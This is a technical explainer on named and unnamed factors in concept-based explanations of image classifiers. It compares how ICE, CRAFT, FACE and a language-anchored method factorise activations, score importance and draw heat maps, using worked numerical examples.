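# Named and unnamed factors in concept-based explanations of image classifiers

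## What is a factor in an explanation of an image classifier, and what does it mean for it to have a name?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "electric guitar". In the process, it computes many intermediate numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A concept-based explanation is a method for finding out what the classifier relied on. It condenses those numbers into a small set of components, or factors (many papers say "concepts"), and estimates how much each one contributed to the label. Most methods identify a factor only by a number, but a few tie it to a word or phrase.

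*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) explains the same photograph of an electric guitar with unnamed factors and with named ones. The classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.99. FACE, an earlier method by one of the same authors, produced heat maps titled Factor 1, Factor 2 and Factor 3, which are coloured overlays marking where in the picture each factor is strong. The paper's new method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, labels its heat maps with phrases, which for guitars include "maple neck" and "tuning pegs". A viewer has to work out what the highlighted region in the Factor 1 map stands for, but can check at once whether the "maple neck" map highlights the neck. The paper reports that it does in photograph after photograph, while the Factor 1 map highlights a different region each time.

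Both maps still come from the same kind of calculation, which determines much of what a name can and cannot do.

### From photograph to activation matrix

The calculation begins by splitting the network in two. The first part, the encoder, turns pixels into features, and the second, the head, turns features into class scores. In ResNet-34, which Akash and colleagues used for their main tests on everyday photographs, the split comes just before the last steps. For a photograph of the standard size, the encoder produces a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each location. Each number is the response of one channel, a pattern detector that the network learned in training, and the whole block of numbers is called the activation map.

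Global average pooling then takes the mean of each channel over the 49 locations, leaving 512 numbers for the picture. The head computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Averaging discards position, so the head receives how strongly a pattern occurred but not where. An explanation that produces heat maps has to recover the position, usually from the grid.

Researchers collect the activations of many pictures, usually of one class, into a table called the activation matrix A. Its columns are the channels, and its rows depend on the method. ICE, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) present in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, gives every grid location its own row, as does Language-Anchored Decomposition. With 100 photographs of guitars, that makes 4,900 rows of 512 numbers. Fel, Picard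 and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, cut crops out of the pictures and pool the activations of each crop into one row. No entry of A is negative, because the networks in question replace negative numbers with zero at this point.

### What the factorisation produces

Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates this table by the product of two much smaller ones:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entry in U or W.

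If A has n rows and p columns and the researcher chooses r factors beforehand, U is n by r and W is p by r. An algorithm adjusts U and W to make the sum of squared differences between A and UWᵀ small. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) used 25 factors in *FACE*, as did Akash and colleagues in their main experiments. With 25 factors, U and W together hold about 135,000 numbers, compared with 2.5 million in the guitar table.

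A factor consists of a basis vector and its coefficients. The basis vector is a column of W, a list of 512 channel strengths that can also be seen as a direction in the space of activations. The coefficients are in the matching column of U, one for each row of A, and each measures how strongly the factor is present there. A row of U contains the coefficients of all the factors for one location or crop. Multiplying each basis vector by its coefficient and adding the results approximates the activations there.

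With three channels and two factors, the basis vectors might be (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A location with activations (4, 3, 3) then has coefficients 2 and 1, since 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3). Because no value can be negative, factors can add to each other but never cancel. Fel and colleagues think this makes factors easier to interpret. A guitar, for example, can be described as a neck plus a body plus strings, with no factor that has to mean "minus some of the body".

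Explaining a new photograph does not require a new factorisation. The method keeps W as it is and looks for the coefficients u, none of them negative, that bring uWᵀ closest to the new activations a:

minimise ½‖a − uWᵀ‖² over u ≥ 0.

This is the non-negative least squares problem. In the toy case, a new location might have activations (2, 0, 0). Ordinary least squares would give coefficients of about 0.82 and −0.08. The non-negativity constraint rules out the negative coefficient, so the best fit is 0.8 and 0, which reconstructs (1.6, 0, 0.8). The explanation has no factor for the difference between this reconstruction and the actual activations.

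To draw a heat map, the method puts a factor's 49 coefficients for one photograph back into a 7 by 7 grid, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and stretches the grid over the picture. Zhang and colleagues then keep only the regions above 0.5. (Fel and colleagues, whose rows are whole crops, need a separate step to locate a factor inside a picture.) When the coefficients are rescaled separately for each picture, as in Language-Anchored Decomposition, the strongest location gets a value of 1 whether its coefficient was 3 or 0.03. A map can therefore show a strong region in a picture that hardly contains the factor.

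The same coefficients determine how much a factor adds to the class score. Pooling and the last layer of ResNet-34 are both linear, and Zhang and colleagues show that in networks of this type the score is the sum of one term for each factor, the head's constant, and a contribution from whatever UWᵀ does not reconstruct. Each factor's term is its average coefficient over the picture times a weight that depends only on its basis vector and the head.

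### History: from supplied concepts to factors

This line of research began with concepts that people had already named. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, presented TCAV, a method for testing concepts that people supply. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra" gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, and the TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score rises with a small step in that direction. The concept has a name because a person started with the word and collected pictures to fit it, so TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic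 Concept-based Explanations*, automated this step. Their method, ACE, cuts the pictures of a class into segments at three resolutions, clusters the segments by the similarity of their activations and scores each cluster with TCAV. ACE can find concepts nobody would have thought to test (for "basketball", the most important cluster showed players' jerseys), but its clusters have no names. Matrix factorisation followed, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, treats it and clustering as the two prominent ways of finding concepts inside a network. Zhang and colleagues, who built ICE by modifying ACE, point out that clustering is a crude factorisation in which each row of U holds a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, whereas NMF lets one location contain several factors in different strengths.

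### What counts as a name

People use "name" for three different things. The simplest is the factor index, or column number. "Factor 1" identifies a basis vector in W without describing it. The factorisation doesn't determine the order of the factors, since swapping the first two columns of both W and U leaves the product UWᵀ unchanged. Researchers often number the factors by importance, so that the index shows a factor's rank. Either way, an index applies only within one decomposition, so Factor 1 for guitars has no connection with Factor 1 for axolotls.

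A person can also add a label afterwards, by looking at the crops or regions where a factor's coefficients are highest. Fel and colleagues did this for the class "chain saw" and wrote that the factors "seem to be" the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Two people may well choose different labels. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe ACE's clusters in one word, on average 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would be different claims about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues judged how interpretable factors are partly by how consistently participants labelled them. A label added afterwards has no effect on the calculation, so changing it leaves every coefficient the same.

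Language-Anchored Decomposition starts from a list of phrases, such as "maple neck", scores how well each phrase fits each part of a picture, and learns basis vectors to go with those scores. The scores come from CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training turns the vectors of a matching pair towards the same direction and those of mismatched pairs away from each other. The cosine of the angle between a picture's vector and a phrase's vector then serves as a similarity score, and a higher cosine means a better fit. Because CLIP is a separate network from the classifier being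 explained, a high similarity between a region and "maple neck" is evidence about the picture but doesn't show whether the classifier uses the neck.

Strictly speaking, a named factor is one that the method itself ties to a word or phrase. Using text to fix what a factor refers to, before or during the decomposition, is called language anchoring. A factor that comes from activations alone is an unnamed factor, even if someone later gives it a sensible label. People mainly want names for cross-image consistency, meaning that a factor picks out the same kind of part in every image where that part is visible. A phrase makes it clear what consistency would require, but we still have to check the images to see whether the factor is consistent.

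### Faithfulness and its two scores

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier's output depends on, even if that looks odd to a person. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training pictures for the basketball class and found a jersey in 48, so a network could do well in training by relying on jerseys. For such a network, an explanation that pointed to the ball would be more pleasing but less faithful.

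Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing its factors and measuring the effect on the classifier's output. Bhusal and colleagues define two scores for this, both better when higher, which Akash and colleagues also report. For concept deletion (C-Del), they rank the factors by importance, set the top factor's coefficients to zero at every location, rebuild the activations from the remaining factors and use the head to classify the result. They repeat this with the top two factors, then the top three, until none is left. If the explanation ranked the factors correctly, accuracy should drop sharply early on. C-Del is the area over the accuracy curve. For concept insertion (C-Ins), they start with all coefficients at zero, restore the factors from most to least important, and take the area under the curve.

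Suppose a class has three factors, and accuracy is 1.0 with all of them in place, 0.4 without the top one, 0.1 without the top two and 0 without any. The curve plots accuracy against the share of deleted factors, with straight lines between the points. Each deletion is a step one third wide, and the three strips under the curve have average heights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so the area under it is (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.33. The C-Del score is the area over the curve, about 0.67. A worse ranking of the same three factors could produce accuracies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which would lower the score to about 0.33. C-Del therefore tests the ranking as well as the factors.

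Bhusal and colleagues print a slightly different formula for C-Del. It adds up the losses in accuracy, here 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0, and divides by the number of factors plus one, which gives 0.625. With 25 factors the two versions differ little, but neither can reach 1. Even if the prediction depended entirely on a single factor, the area between straight lines would be at most 0.98, and the printed formula would give at most about 0.96. C-Ins, which Bhusal and colleagues compute with straight lines, also has a maximum of 0.98 if accuracy starts from zero.

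C-Ins and C-Del are both computed from rebuilt activations, without removing the neck from the photograph of the guitar. They also don't depend on the factors' names, so swapping the phrases "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" after the calculation leaves both scores unchanged.

Deletion scores from different papers need careful comparison, because some authors report the area under the curve, where lower is better, and others report the area over it, where higher is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko reported the area under the curve in *RISE* (2018), where they deleted pixels instead of factors. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) includes an albatross photograph with a deletion score of 0.27, which means roughly that 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the albatross altogether. C-Del is derived from a measure by Samek and colleagues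 that uses the area over the curve. Fel and colleagues delete factors, as Bhusal and colleagues do, but they plot the change in the model's output and mark their deletion curves "lower is better". In the three-factor example above, the area under the curve is 0.33 and the area over it is 0.67.

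## How do ICE, CRAFT and FACE compute their factors, and what do they show in place of a name?

ICE and CRAFT learn their factors from activations alone, while FACE also uses the classifier's predictions. All three treat one class at a time and leave the user to work out what each factor means. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), the doctoral thesis of CRAFT's first author, divides methods of this kind into an extraction phase, which finds the basis vectors, and an importance phase, which estimates how much each vector matters to the output. The three methods differ in these phases and in the pictures they show the user.

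### ICE: one row for every location

ICE works on the last feature map, the grid of activations just before global average pooling. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues explained was ResNet-50, whose last grid has 49 locations with 2,048 channels each. A thousand photographs of one class therefore fill 49,000 rows of A. ICE searches for the non-negative U and W that minimise

‖A − UWᵀ‖_F,

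which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and those of UWᵀ.

CRAFT and FACE factorise pooled activations, whereas ICE factorises the activation grid itself. ICE pools only afterwards, averaging a factor's 49 coefficients to get one number for the whole image.

ICE fits W to the training pictures of a class and then keeps it fixed, so Factor 3 for that class is the same direction in activation space in every picture, though it may not mark the same part of the object each time.

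The fixed basis makes importance easy to calculate. Let wⱼ be the basis vector of factor j, and v the list of weights by which the head multiplies the channels to get the score for the class. The factor's weight is then

wⱼ · v,

the sum of the products of matching entries, which is the same for every picture. Take the toy basis vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) again, with a head that multiplies the three channels by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The first factor's weight is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1, and the second's is 3 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.5. A picture with average coefficients of 2 and 1 gets 2.2 points from the first factor and loses 0.5 to the second. A factor can therefore count against a class even though its coefficients are never negative.

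For an earlier layer, where the rest of the network is not linear, Zhang and colleagues would estimate the weight as TCAV does, from the average slope of the class score along the basis vector. They prefer the last layer partly because that slope can vary from picture to picture.

ICE shows prototypes in place of a name. It picks the training pictures with the highest average coefficients for a factor and highlights the regions where the rescaled coefficients exceed 0.5. Zhang and colleagues showed participants in their user study five pictures for each factor. For a new photograph, ICE shows each factor's prototypes beside the matching region, along with the factor's coefficient and weight. The user has to work out what the prototypes have in common and apply that to the new photograph. Since the prototypes are the pictures in which the factor is strongest, the user learns little from them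 about what the factor marks where it is weak.

### What ICE gives up by using NMF

The word "invertible" in ICE's full name means that its factors can be converted back into predictions. Multiplying U by Wᵀ gives approximate activations that the head can classify, so researchers can check how much the factorisation loses. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 200 classes of birds. They tried 5 to 50 factors and compared NMF with clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), a factorisation that allows negative values.

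ICE counted how often the rebuilt activations led to the same label as the originals and measured how far the score of the correct class moved. PCA did best on both measures. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of factors grew, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more factors, replacing the original activations with those rebuilt by PCA or NMF lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%.

Unlike NMF, PCA measures activations from a separately stored average, and its components can subtract as well as add. For a given number of components, no other linear method of this form reconstructs the activations with a smaller squared error. But subtraction makes the components hard to interpret, because one might mean something like "more mouth and less eye". Participants in the user study were also worse at matching PCA's factors to image regions than NMF's. Zhang and colleagues therefore accepted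 a small loss of fidelity to get factors that people could recognise more easily.

Fel and colleagues make a different criticism of ICE, arguing that factorising individual locations produces factors that are too local. Their illustration, which is not a measured result, is that grass at the bottom of a picture becomes a different concept from grass at the top. ICE's objective does not require this separation. A row of A holds no coordinates, and all rows share the same W, so two patches of grass with similar activations will get similar coefficients wherever they are. They can still fall into different factors if the network responds differently to them, for instance because their surroundings differ.

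### CRAFT: one row for every crop

CRAFT starts with the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because Fel and colleagues wanted to explain the classifier's decisions rather than the labellers'. It takes random crops of these images, enlarges each one to the network's input size, and computes the pooled activations that form the crop's row of A. ACE used irregular segments surrounded by a plain fill, which can introduce artefacts. Crops are less likely to do so, since modern networks are often trained on crops.

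The objective is almost the same as ICE's:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖_F² over U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Squaring the norm and halving it doesn't change which U and W are best, so the two factorisations differ in the rows. Finding the best pair exactly is intractable for large tables, so Fel and colleagues hold W fixed while they solve for U, then hold U fixed while they solve for W, and repeat. Each step is easy to solve, but the procedure can stop at one of several solutions. They used 25 factors in all their experiments.

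Networks tend to merge the patterns of a class in layers closer to the output, so a factor from a late layer can combine several patterns. CRAFT splits a factor that is hard to understand into sub-factors. It selects the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that factor, computes their activations at an earlier layer and runs NMF on those activations.

In one test, Fel and colleagues showed people a crop that belonged to both a factor and one of its sub-factors, and asked which group it fit better. Machine-learning experts chose the sub-factor 76% of the time and other participants 75%. This test should favor the narrower group, and the sub-factors' advantage was smaller when participants had to spot an intruder among five crops.

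### How CRAFT scores a factor

CRAFT scores importance by disturbing the coefficients and watching the output. It draws a random multiplier between 0 and 1 for each factor, multiplies the factor's coefficients by it, rebuilds the activations and passes them to the head. If M is the list of multipliers and h the head, the output is

Y = h((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ),

where ⊙ means that each column of U is multiplied by its own entry of M. After many draws, Fel and colleagues calculate the total Sobol index of factor i, a measure from the statistical study of how a model's output depends on its inputs:

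Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y).

M₋ᵢ stands for all multipliers except the one for factor i. The numerator is the variance of the output when only factor i's multiplier changes, averaged over many settings of the others. The denominator is the variance of the output when all multipliers change together. An index near 0 means that the factor hardly affects the output.

With a linear head, if factor i contributes cᵢ points to the class score, its index is cᵢ² divided by the sum of the squares of all the contributions. In the toy picture the contributions were 2.2 and −0.5, so the indices are 4.84 / 5.09, or about 0.95, and 0.25 / 5.09, or about 0.05. Because squaring removes the sign, a factor that lowers the class score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount, whereas ICE's weights distinguish the two.

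The index is more useful when factors interact, as they can when CRAFT works on an earlier layer. Suppose the output is the product of two multipliers, so neither factor has any effect without the other. Each factor then has a total index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the variance from the interaction.

Fel and colleagues compared the ranking of factors by Sobol index with TCAV's ranking on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, using five random seeds. Removing or restoring factors in Sobol order changed the class score faster than using TCAV's order. The advantage also appeared with factors from other methods, including PCA, so it doesn't depend on NMF.

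### How CRAFT finds a factor in a picture

To locate a factor in an image, CRAFT traces the factor's coefficient back to the pixels that affect it. Ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradients of the activations with respect to the pixels. The gradients of the coefficients with respect to the activations are harder to compute, because each coefficient is the solution of a minimisation problem and has no simple formula to differentiate.

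CRAFT solves this with implicit differentiation. At the best solution, every coefficient meets one of two conditions. Either it is positive and a tiny change in it leaves the error level, or it is zero and raising it would not reduce the error. These conditions connect the coefficients to the activations, and differentiating the conditions shows how the coefficients respond when the activations change. If z collects U, W and the auxiliary variables that enforce non-negativity, and F(z, A) = 0 expresses the conditions, then

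∂z/∂A = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂A.

The toy location with activations (2, 0, 0) had coefficients of 0.8 and 0. Raising the first channel from 2 to 2.1 raises the first coefficient to 0.84 and leaves the second at 0. A matrix pseudo-inverse, the usual shortcut, would not enforce the non-negativity constraint, so the computed second coefficient would also change.

This slope lets Fel and colleagues apply any of the usual heat-map techniques to a single factor. They used Grad-CAM, which combines activations with slopes. The user sees a heat map for each important factor, the crops in which that factor's coefficient is highest, and a chart of the Sobol indices.

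CRAFT's best-known example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. An ordinary heat map shows which regions mattered but not why. CRAFT showed crops for its two most influential factors, and the researchers had to look at them and decide what they had in common. They described one set as "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's shovel pictures, and the other as "ski pants", which people typically wear to clear snow from their driveways.

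### Did CRAFT's pictures help people?

Fel and colleagues tested whether people could use such explanations to learn how a classifier behaves. Participants saw five pictures with the classifier's predictions and an explanation for each. They then guessed its predictions for seven new pictures without explanations, and repeated this cycle three times. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

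CRAFT scored 1.53 on telling huskies from wolves, where the classifier had a hidden bias, and 1.15 on classifying leaves, where an untrained person has trouble seeing what the classifier relies on. It scored 0.87 on telling red foxes from kit foxes, a task about complicated failures. Participants who saw CRAFT's explanations averaged 94% accuracy on the huskies, compared with 62% for people without explanations. On the foxes they averaged 52%, which is close to guessing between two answers, compared with 60% for people without explanations.

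The husky result is strong compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, the best ordinary heat-map method on that task, and 1.15 for ACE. The leaf result is less impressive, since two ordinary heat-map methods reached 1.13 and only 32 people used CRAFT. On the foxes, no method scored above 1. The study did not include ICE, so it can't show whether crops are better than grid locations.

In the husky task, participants who saw only the crops, with no names and no heat maps for individual pictures, still scored 1.38. For a simple bias, a good set of examples may be enough for people to recognise the pattern and use it on new pictures.

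This depends on the examples having something recognisable in common. Fel and colleagues admit that "in some cases, concepts are difficult to clearly define", and that people who try to label them may introduce confirmation and selection bias. They suggest using image-captioning methods to describe the crops, though such captions, like any labels added afterwards, would not change the factors.

CRAFT also returned factors when run on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about chain saws or any other object. These factors were mostly groups of crops with similar colours. They looked very different from the factors of a trained network, which is reassuring, but the experiment also shows that NMF returns factors whether or not the network has learned anything worth naming.

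### FACE: rebuilding the prediction as well

FACE uses crops, as CRAFT does, but takes them with a sliding window 64 pixels wide. Bhusal and colleagues collected at least 1,000 pictures of each ImageNet class, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Fel and colleagues had warned against leaving out misclassified pictures, because doing so can hide biases and failures. For example, FACE would not have used the moon photograph to learn its factors for shovels.

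The main change is in the objective. ICE and CRAFT try only to reproduce the activations, whereas FACE also tries to reproduce the classifier's predictions:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖_F² + λ · KL(p‖q) over U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations, and q is the list it computes from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far q is from p:

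KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c),

with one term for each class c. It is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much the predictions count relative to the activations.

The extra term is needed because a small error in the activations can still change the prediction. NMF rebuilt the toy location (2, 0, 0) as (1.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose the head scores one class with the weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and another with (0, 0, 2). The original activations give scores of 1.0 and 0, so the first class wins. The rebuilt activations give 0.88 and 1.6, so the second class wins. An error of the same size in a channel that the head ignores would have changed neither score. Reconstruction error does not reflect this difference because it weights all channels equally.

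Bhusal and colleagues can't use the standard NMF algorithms because the new term depends on the head. Instead, they adjust U and W in small steps that reduce the total, setting any negative entry to zero after each step. The network stays unchanged. For one class with 1,500 pictures, the calculation took about half a minute on an older graphics card. The result depends heavily on the starting point. For the class "golf", the KL was 0.09 with a structured starting point and 1.49 with a random one.

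A known result, Pinsker's inequality, turns the KL value into a limit on how far the predictions can have moved:

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q)).

The left side adds up the changes in all the class probabilities and can be at most 2. The inequality gives no guarantee in advance, because it requires running the method and measuring the KL it reached. It also applies to ICE and CRAFT once someone has measured their KL. A small total change can still change the label, since two classes with nearly equal probabilities can easily swap places.

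### How well FACE preserves predictions

Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, rebuilt their activations with each method and ran the classifier head on the rebuilt activations. The largest failure they report was in the "Train" class from the COCO photo collection, where the classifier kept the correct label for only 40% of the pictures with CRAFT. With FACE, it kept the label for all of them, as it did in every other class they tested. For "English springer", the classifier also kept the label with ICE and CRAFT, but the predicted probabilities shifted considerably.

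The averages are less dramatic. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the KL was 0.359 for ICE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE. By Pinsker's inequality, these values limit the average change in the probabilities to about 0.85, 0.69 and 0.66, so FACE's guarantee is only slightly tighter than CRAFT's. FACE's advantage was clearer with MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where its KL was 0.221 and CRAFT's was 0.400. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error of the three but the highest KL, which supports the argument that reproducing activations doesn't by itself preserve predictions.

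It is less certain that the KL term accounts for FACE's improvement on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues recommend a small λ there, such as 10⁻⁵. Their appendix lists the KL for a wide range of λ values, again with ResNet-34 and 25 factors. The KL stays at 0.302 from λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the term has practically no influence, up to λ = 10⁻⁵, and is higher at every larger value listed. On these figures, the recommended setting made no visible difference, and FACE did worse than CRAFT, which scored 0.240. The 0.302 also conflicts with the 0.220 reported for FACE in the main results.

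The rise in KL is odd, because giving the term more weight should lower it if the algorithm finds the best solution. The algorithm probably doesn't find it, and the FACE paper says that large weights make the optimisation difficult.

Other results do suggest that the KL term has a real effect. Replacing it with the squared error of the class scores raised the KL on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315. On four classes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a much larger λ of 10⁵ worked well, and the KL was 0.021 for FACE and 0.110 for CRAFT. FACE seems to preserve predictions better overall, but on ImageNet its starting point and step-by-step algorithm may account for part of the gain.

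FACE measures importance with CRAFT's Sobol indices and, much like CRAFT, shows the user image patches in which a factor is strong. Its insertion and deletion tests use a coefficient at every grid location, and such coefficients can be overlaid on an image, as in ICE.

Any names again come from the researchers. For pictures of rabbits, Bhusal and colleagues described CRAFT's most important factor as "head" and FACE's as "fur (body)". They take this as a sign that FACE reflects what the network uses, even where people would expect something else. Their measurements of how well the factors together reproduce the prediction support part of that claim. The researchers didn't test whether "fur" is the right word for the patches, and the paper includes no user study.

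FACE's KL term depends only on the product UWᵀ, so it pushes the factors together towards the right prediction without determining what any single factor represents.

### The three methods side by side

| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row of A | One grid location | Pooled activations of a random crop | Pooled activations of a sliding-window crop |
| Pictures used | Training pictures of one class | Pictures the classifier assigns to the class | Correctly classified pictures of the class |
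| What it minimises | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error plus λ times KL |
| Importance | Basis vector times head weights, with a sign | Total Sobol index, without a sign | Total Sobol index, without a sign |
| Position in a picture | Coefficients on the grid | Slopes traced back to the pixels | Coefficients on the grid |
| Shown in place of a name | Prototype pictures with regions above 0.5 highlighted | Crops with the highest coefficients, plus heat maps | Patches in which the factor is strong |

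## Why can one factor index highlight different parts in different images?

The reason depends on whether the heat maps come from the same fit. Within one fit, Factor 1 is the same basis vector for every image. If its heat map highlights the body of one guitar and the neck of another, the cause is what the vector represents, differences between the images, or how the method draws its heat maps.

Each new fit produces a new W, and its Factor 1 may be a different vector. This can happen when the class, layer or network changes, and sometimes when the same data are fitted from a different starting point. Basis vectors from ResNet-50 and ResNet-34 have different lengths because the networks' last grids have different numbers of channels.

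### One direction, two parts

Suppose a network has two channels, one that responds to guitar bodies and the other to necks, and each picture has two locations. In a full shot of a guitar, the body location has activations (4, 0) and the neck location has (0, 2). In a close-up of the neck, the body location has (2, 0) and the neck location has (0, 4). Averaging over the two locations gives one pooled row per picture, (2, 1) for the full shot and (1, 2) for the close-up.

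An NMF with a single factor has to describe both rows as multiples of one basis vector. The best choice is (1, 1), with a coefficient of 1.5 for each picture. To draw the heat maps, we keep (1, 1) and fit each location separately. The best coefficient for a location with activations (a, b) is (a + b)/2, which gives:

| | Body | Neck |
|---|---|---|
| Full shot | 2 | 1 |
| Close-up | 1 | 2 |

The map peaks on the body in the full shot and on the neck in the close-up, although the basis vector is the same in both and the classifier head gives the factor the same weight in every picture. The factor represents "body or neck" in equal parts, so its map peaks wherever the combined response is strongest. It lacks cross-image consistency because both parts are visible in both pictures, yet the map peaks on a different one each time.

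Factorising the four locations separately, with two factors, solves the problem. The rows are then (4, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, with one factor for each part. Akash and colleagues similarly favour one row per location, arguing that pooling averages out the structure of individual parts. CRAFT and FACE fall between the two arrangements because they pool over crops, and a small crop may show only a neck. The example is therefore an extreme case of pooling's effect.

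### What else can move the peak

Separate rows are not enough if there are too few factors. With one factor for the four guitar locations, every direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the same error, half of the total sum of squares, so minimizing the error does not favor a part over a mixture. A real guitar class also contains strings, hands, stages and amplifiers, and with too few factors, some of these have to share one. Adding factors helps, but it can also split one part between several of them. If dark necks and pale necks end up in separate factors, each index will mark the neck in some images and miss it in others.

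Parts that always occur together are harder to separate. If every row contained body and neck in the same proportion, say (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3), the single vector (2, 1) would reproduce them all, and nothing in the data would make NMF split it, even with extra factors. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) reports a similar problem with 256 small pictures of a swimmer, who has a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. Every picture contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, so a factorisation can attach the whole torso to the four positions of one limb, or a quarter of it to all 16 factors, and reproduce every picture exactly.

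Some features often appear together in photographs. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) describe a ResNet-50 that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. A factor that mixed carved faces with darkness could peak on a face in one picture and on the night sky in another.

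The layer also matters, because late layers tend to merge the patterns of a class. The usual explanation, which Fel and colleagues adopt, is that the classifier has to be able to separate its classes with a linear rule by the final layer. If the neck and body of a guitar both end up near (3, 3), no factorisation at that layer can separate them. Earlier layers merge less, but they respond more to edges and textures, which is one reason ICE and FACE work near the output. ICE's weights are therefore easiest to calculate at the layer where parts are most likely to blend.

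Even a pure factor can mislead when its part is missing from the picture. Suppose the fit has a pure neck factor, (0, 1), and a pure body factor, (1, 0). A new photograph shows a guitar's body on a wooden table, with the neck out of frame. The body location has activations (3, 0), and the table has (0.5, 0.3) because the neck channel responds weakly to wood. The neck factor's coefficients are 0 on the body and 0.3 on the table, so its map marks the table. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid such cases in their user study by testing each factor on pictures from the 10% in which it was strongest, so that nobody would have to find a dog's tail in a picture of the dog's front half. That was sensible for measuring whether people could recognise factors, but participants didn't see what a factor marks when its part is absent.

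Rescaling each picture separately makes these effects look stronger than they are. If u is the coefficient at one location, and u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest in that picture, the map shows

(u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min).

Coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01 become 1 and 0, just as 2 and 1 do. The two guitar maps are therefore complete opposites, even though the weaker part has half the coefficient of the stronger one in each picture. Adding a blank background location with a coefficient of 0 would raise the weaker part to 0.5, but ICE highlights only values above 0.5, so a reader would still see only the body in the full shot and only the neck in the close-up.

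Scaling all the maps by the same maximum would show how faint a factor is, and so does printing a number beside each map. ICE prints the factor's coefficient for a new photograph. Akash and colleagues print each factor's share of the reconstruction, which they calculate from the size of its coefficients and the length of its basis vector.

Fel and colleagues complain that ICE separates grass at the top of a picture from grass at the bottom. This would be the reverse fault, in which one kind of thing ends up under several indices, so a single index would mark grass in some pictures but not in others. Since ICE's rows hold no coordinates, this could happen only if the network itself responded differently to the two patches. Bhusal and colleagues repeat the criticism in passing, but a fair test would have to compare the activations of similar grass in different places.

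### Two exact answers for the same table

All of these causes operate with W fixed. We can see what can happen when W changes by using the pooled guitar rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) again, this time with two factors. One exact factorisation sets U = A and W = I, the identity matrix. Factor 1 is then (1, 0), the pure body direction, with a coefficient of 2 in the full shot and 1 in the close-up.

Another exact factorisation sets U = I and W = A. Factor 1 is then (2, 1), the pooled activation of the full shot. Its coefficient is 1 in the full shot and 0 in the close-up, whereas with W = I the close-up contains some of Factor 1. Both factorisations have zero error, but the factors are parts of guitars when W = I and whole photographs when W = A.

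There are infinitely many answers between these two. The basis vectors (4, 1) and (1, 4), for example, reproduce the full shot with coefficients 7/15 and 2/15, and the close-up with the same coefficients in reverse. Donoho and Stodden explain this geometrically. Each row of A is an arrow, and the basis vectors are the edges of a cone that must enclose all the arrows. The edges can't have negative entries. When every activation is greater than zero, there is a gap between the arrows and the axes, so we can start with the axes as basis vectors, add a small number δ to every entry, and still enclose the arrows. In the guitar example, δ can rise from 0, which gives W = I, to 1, which gives W = A.

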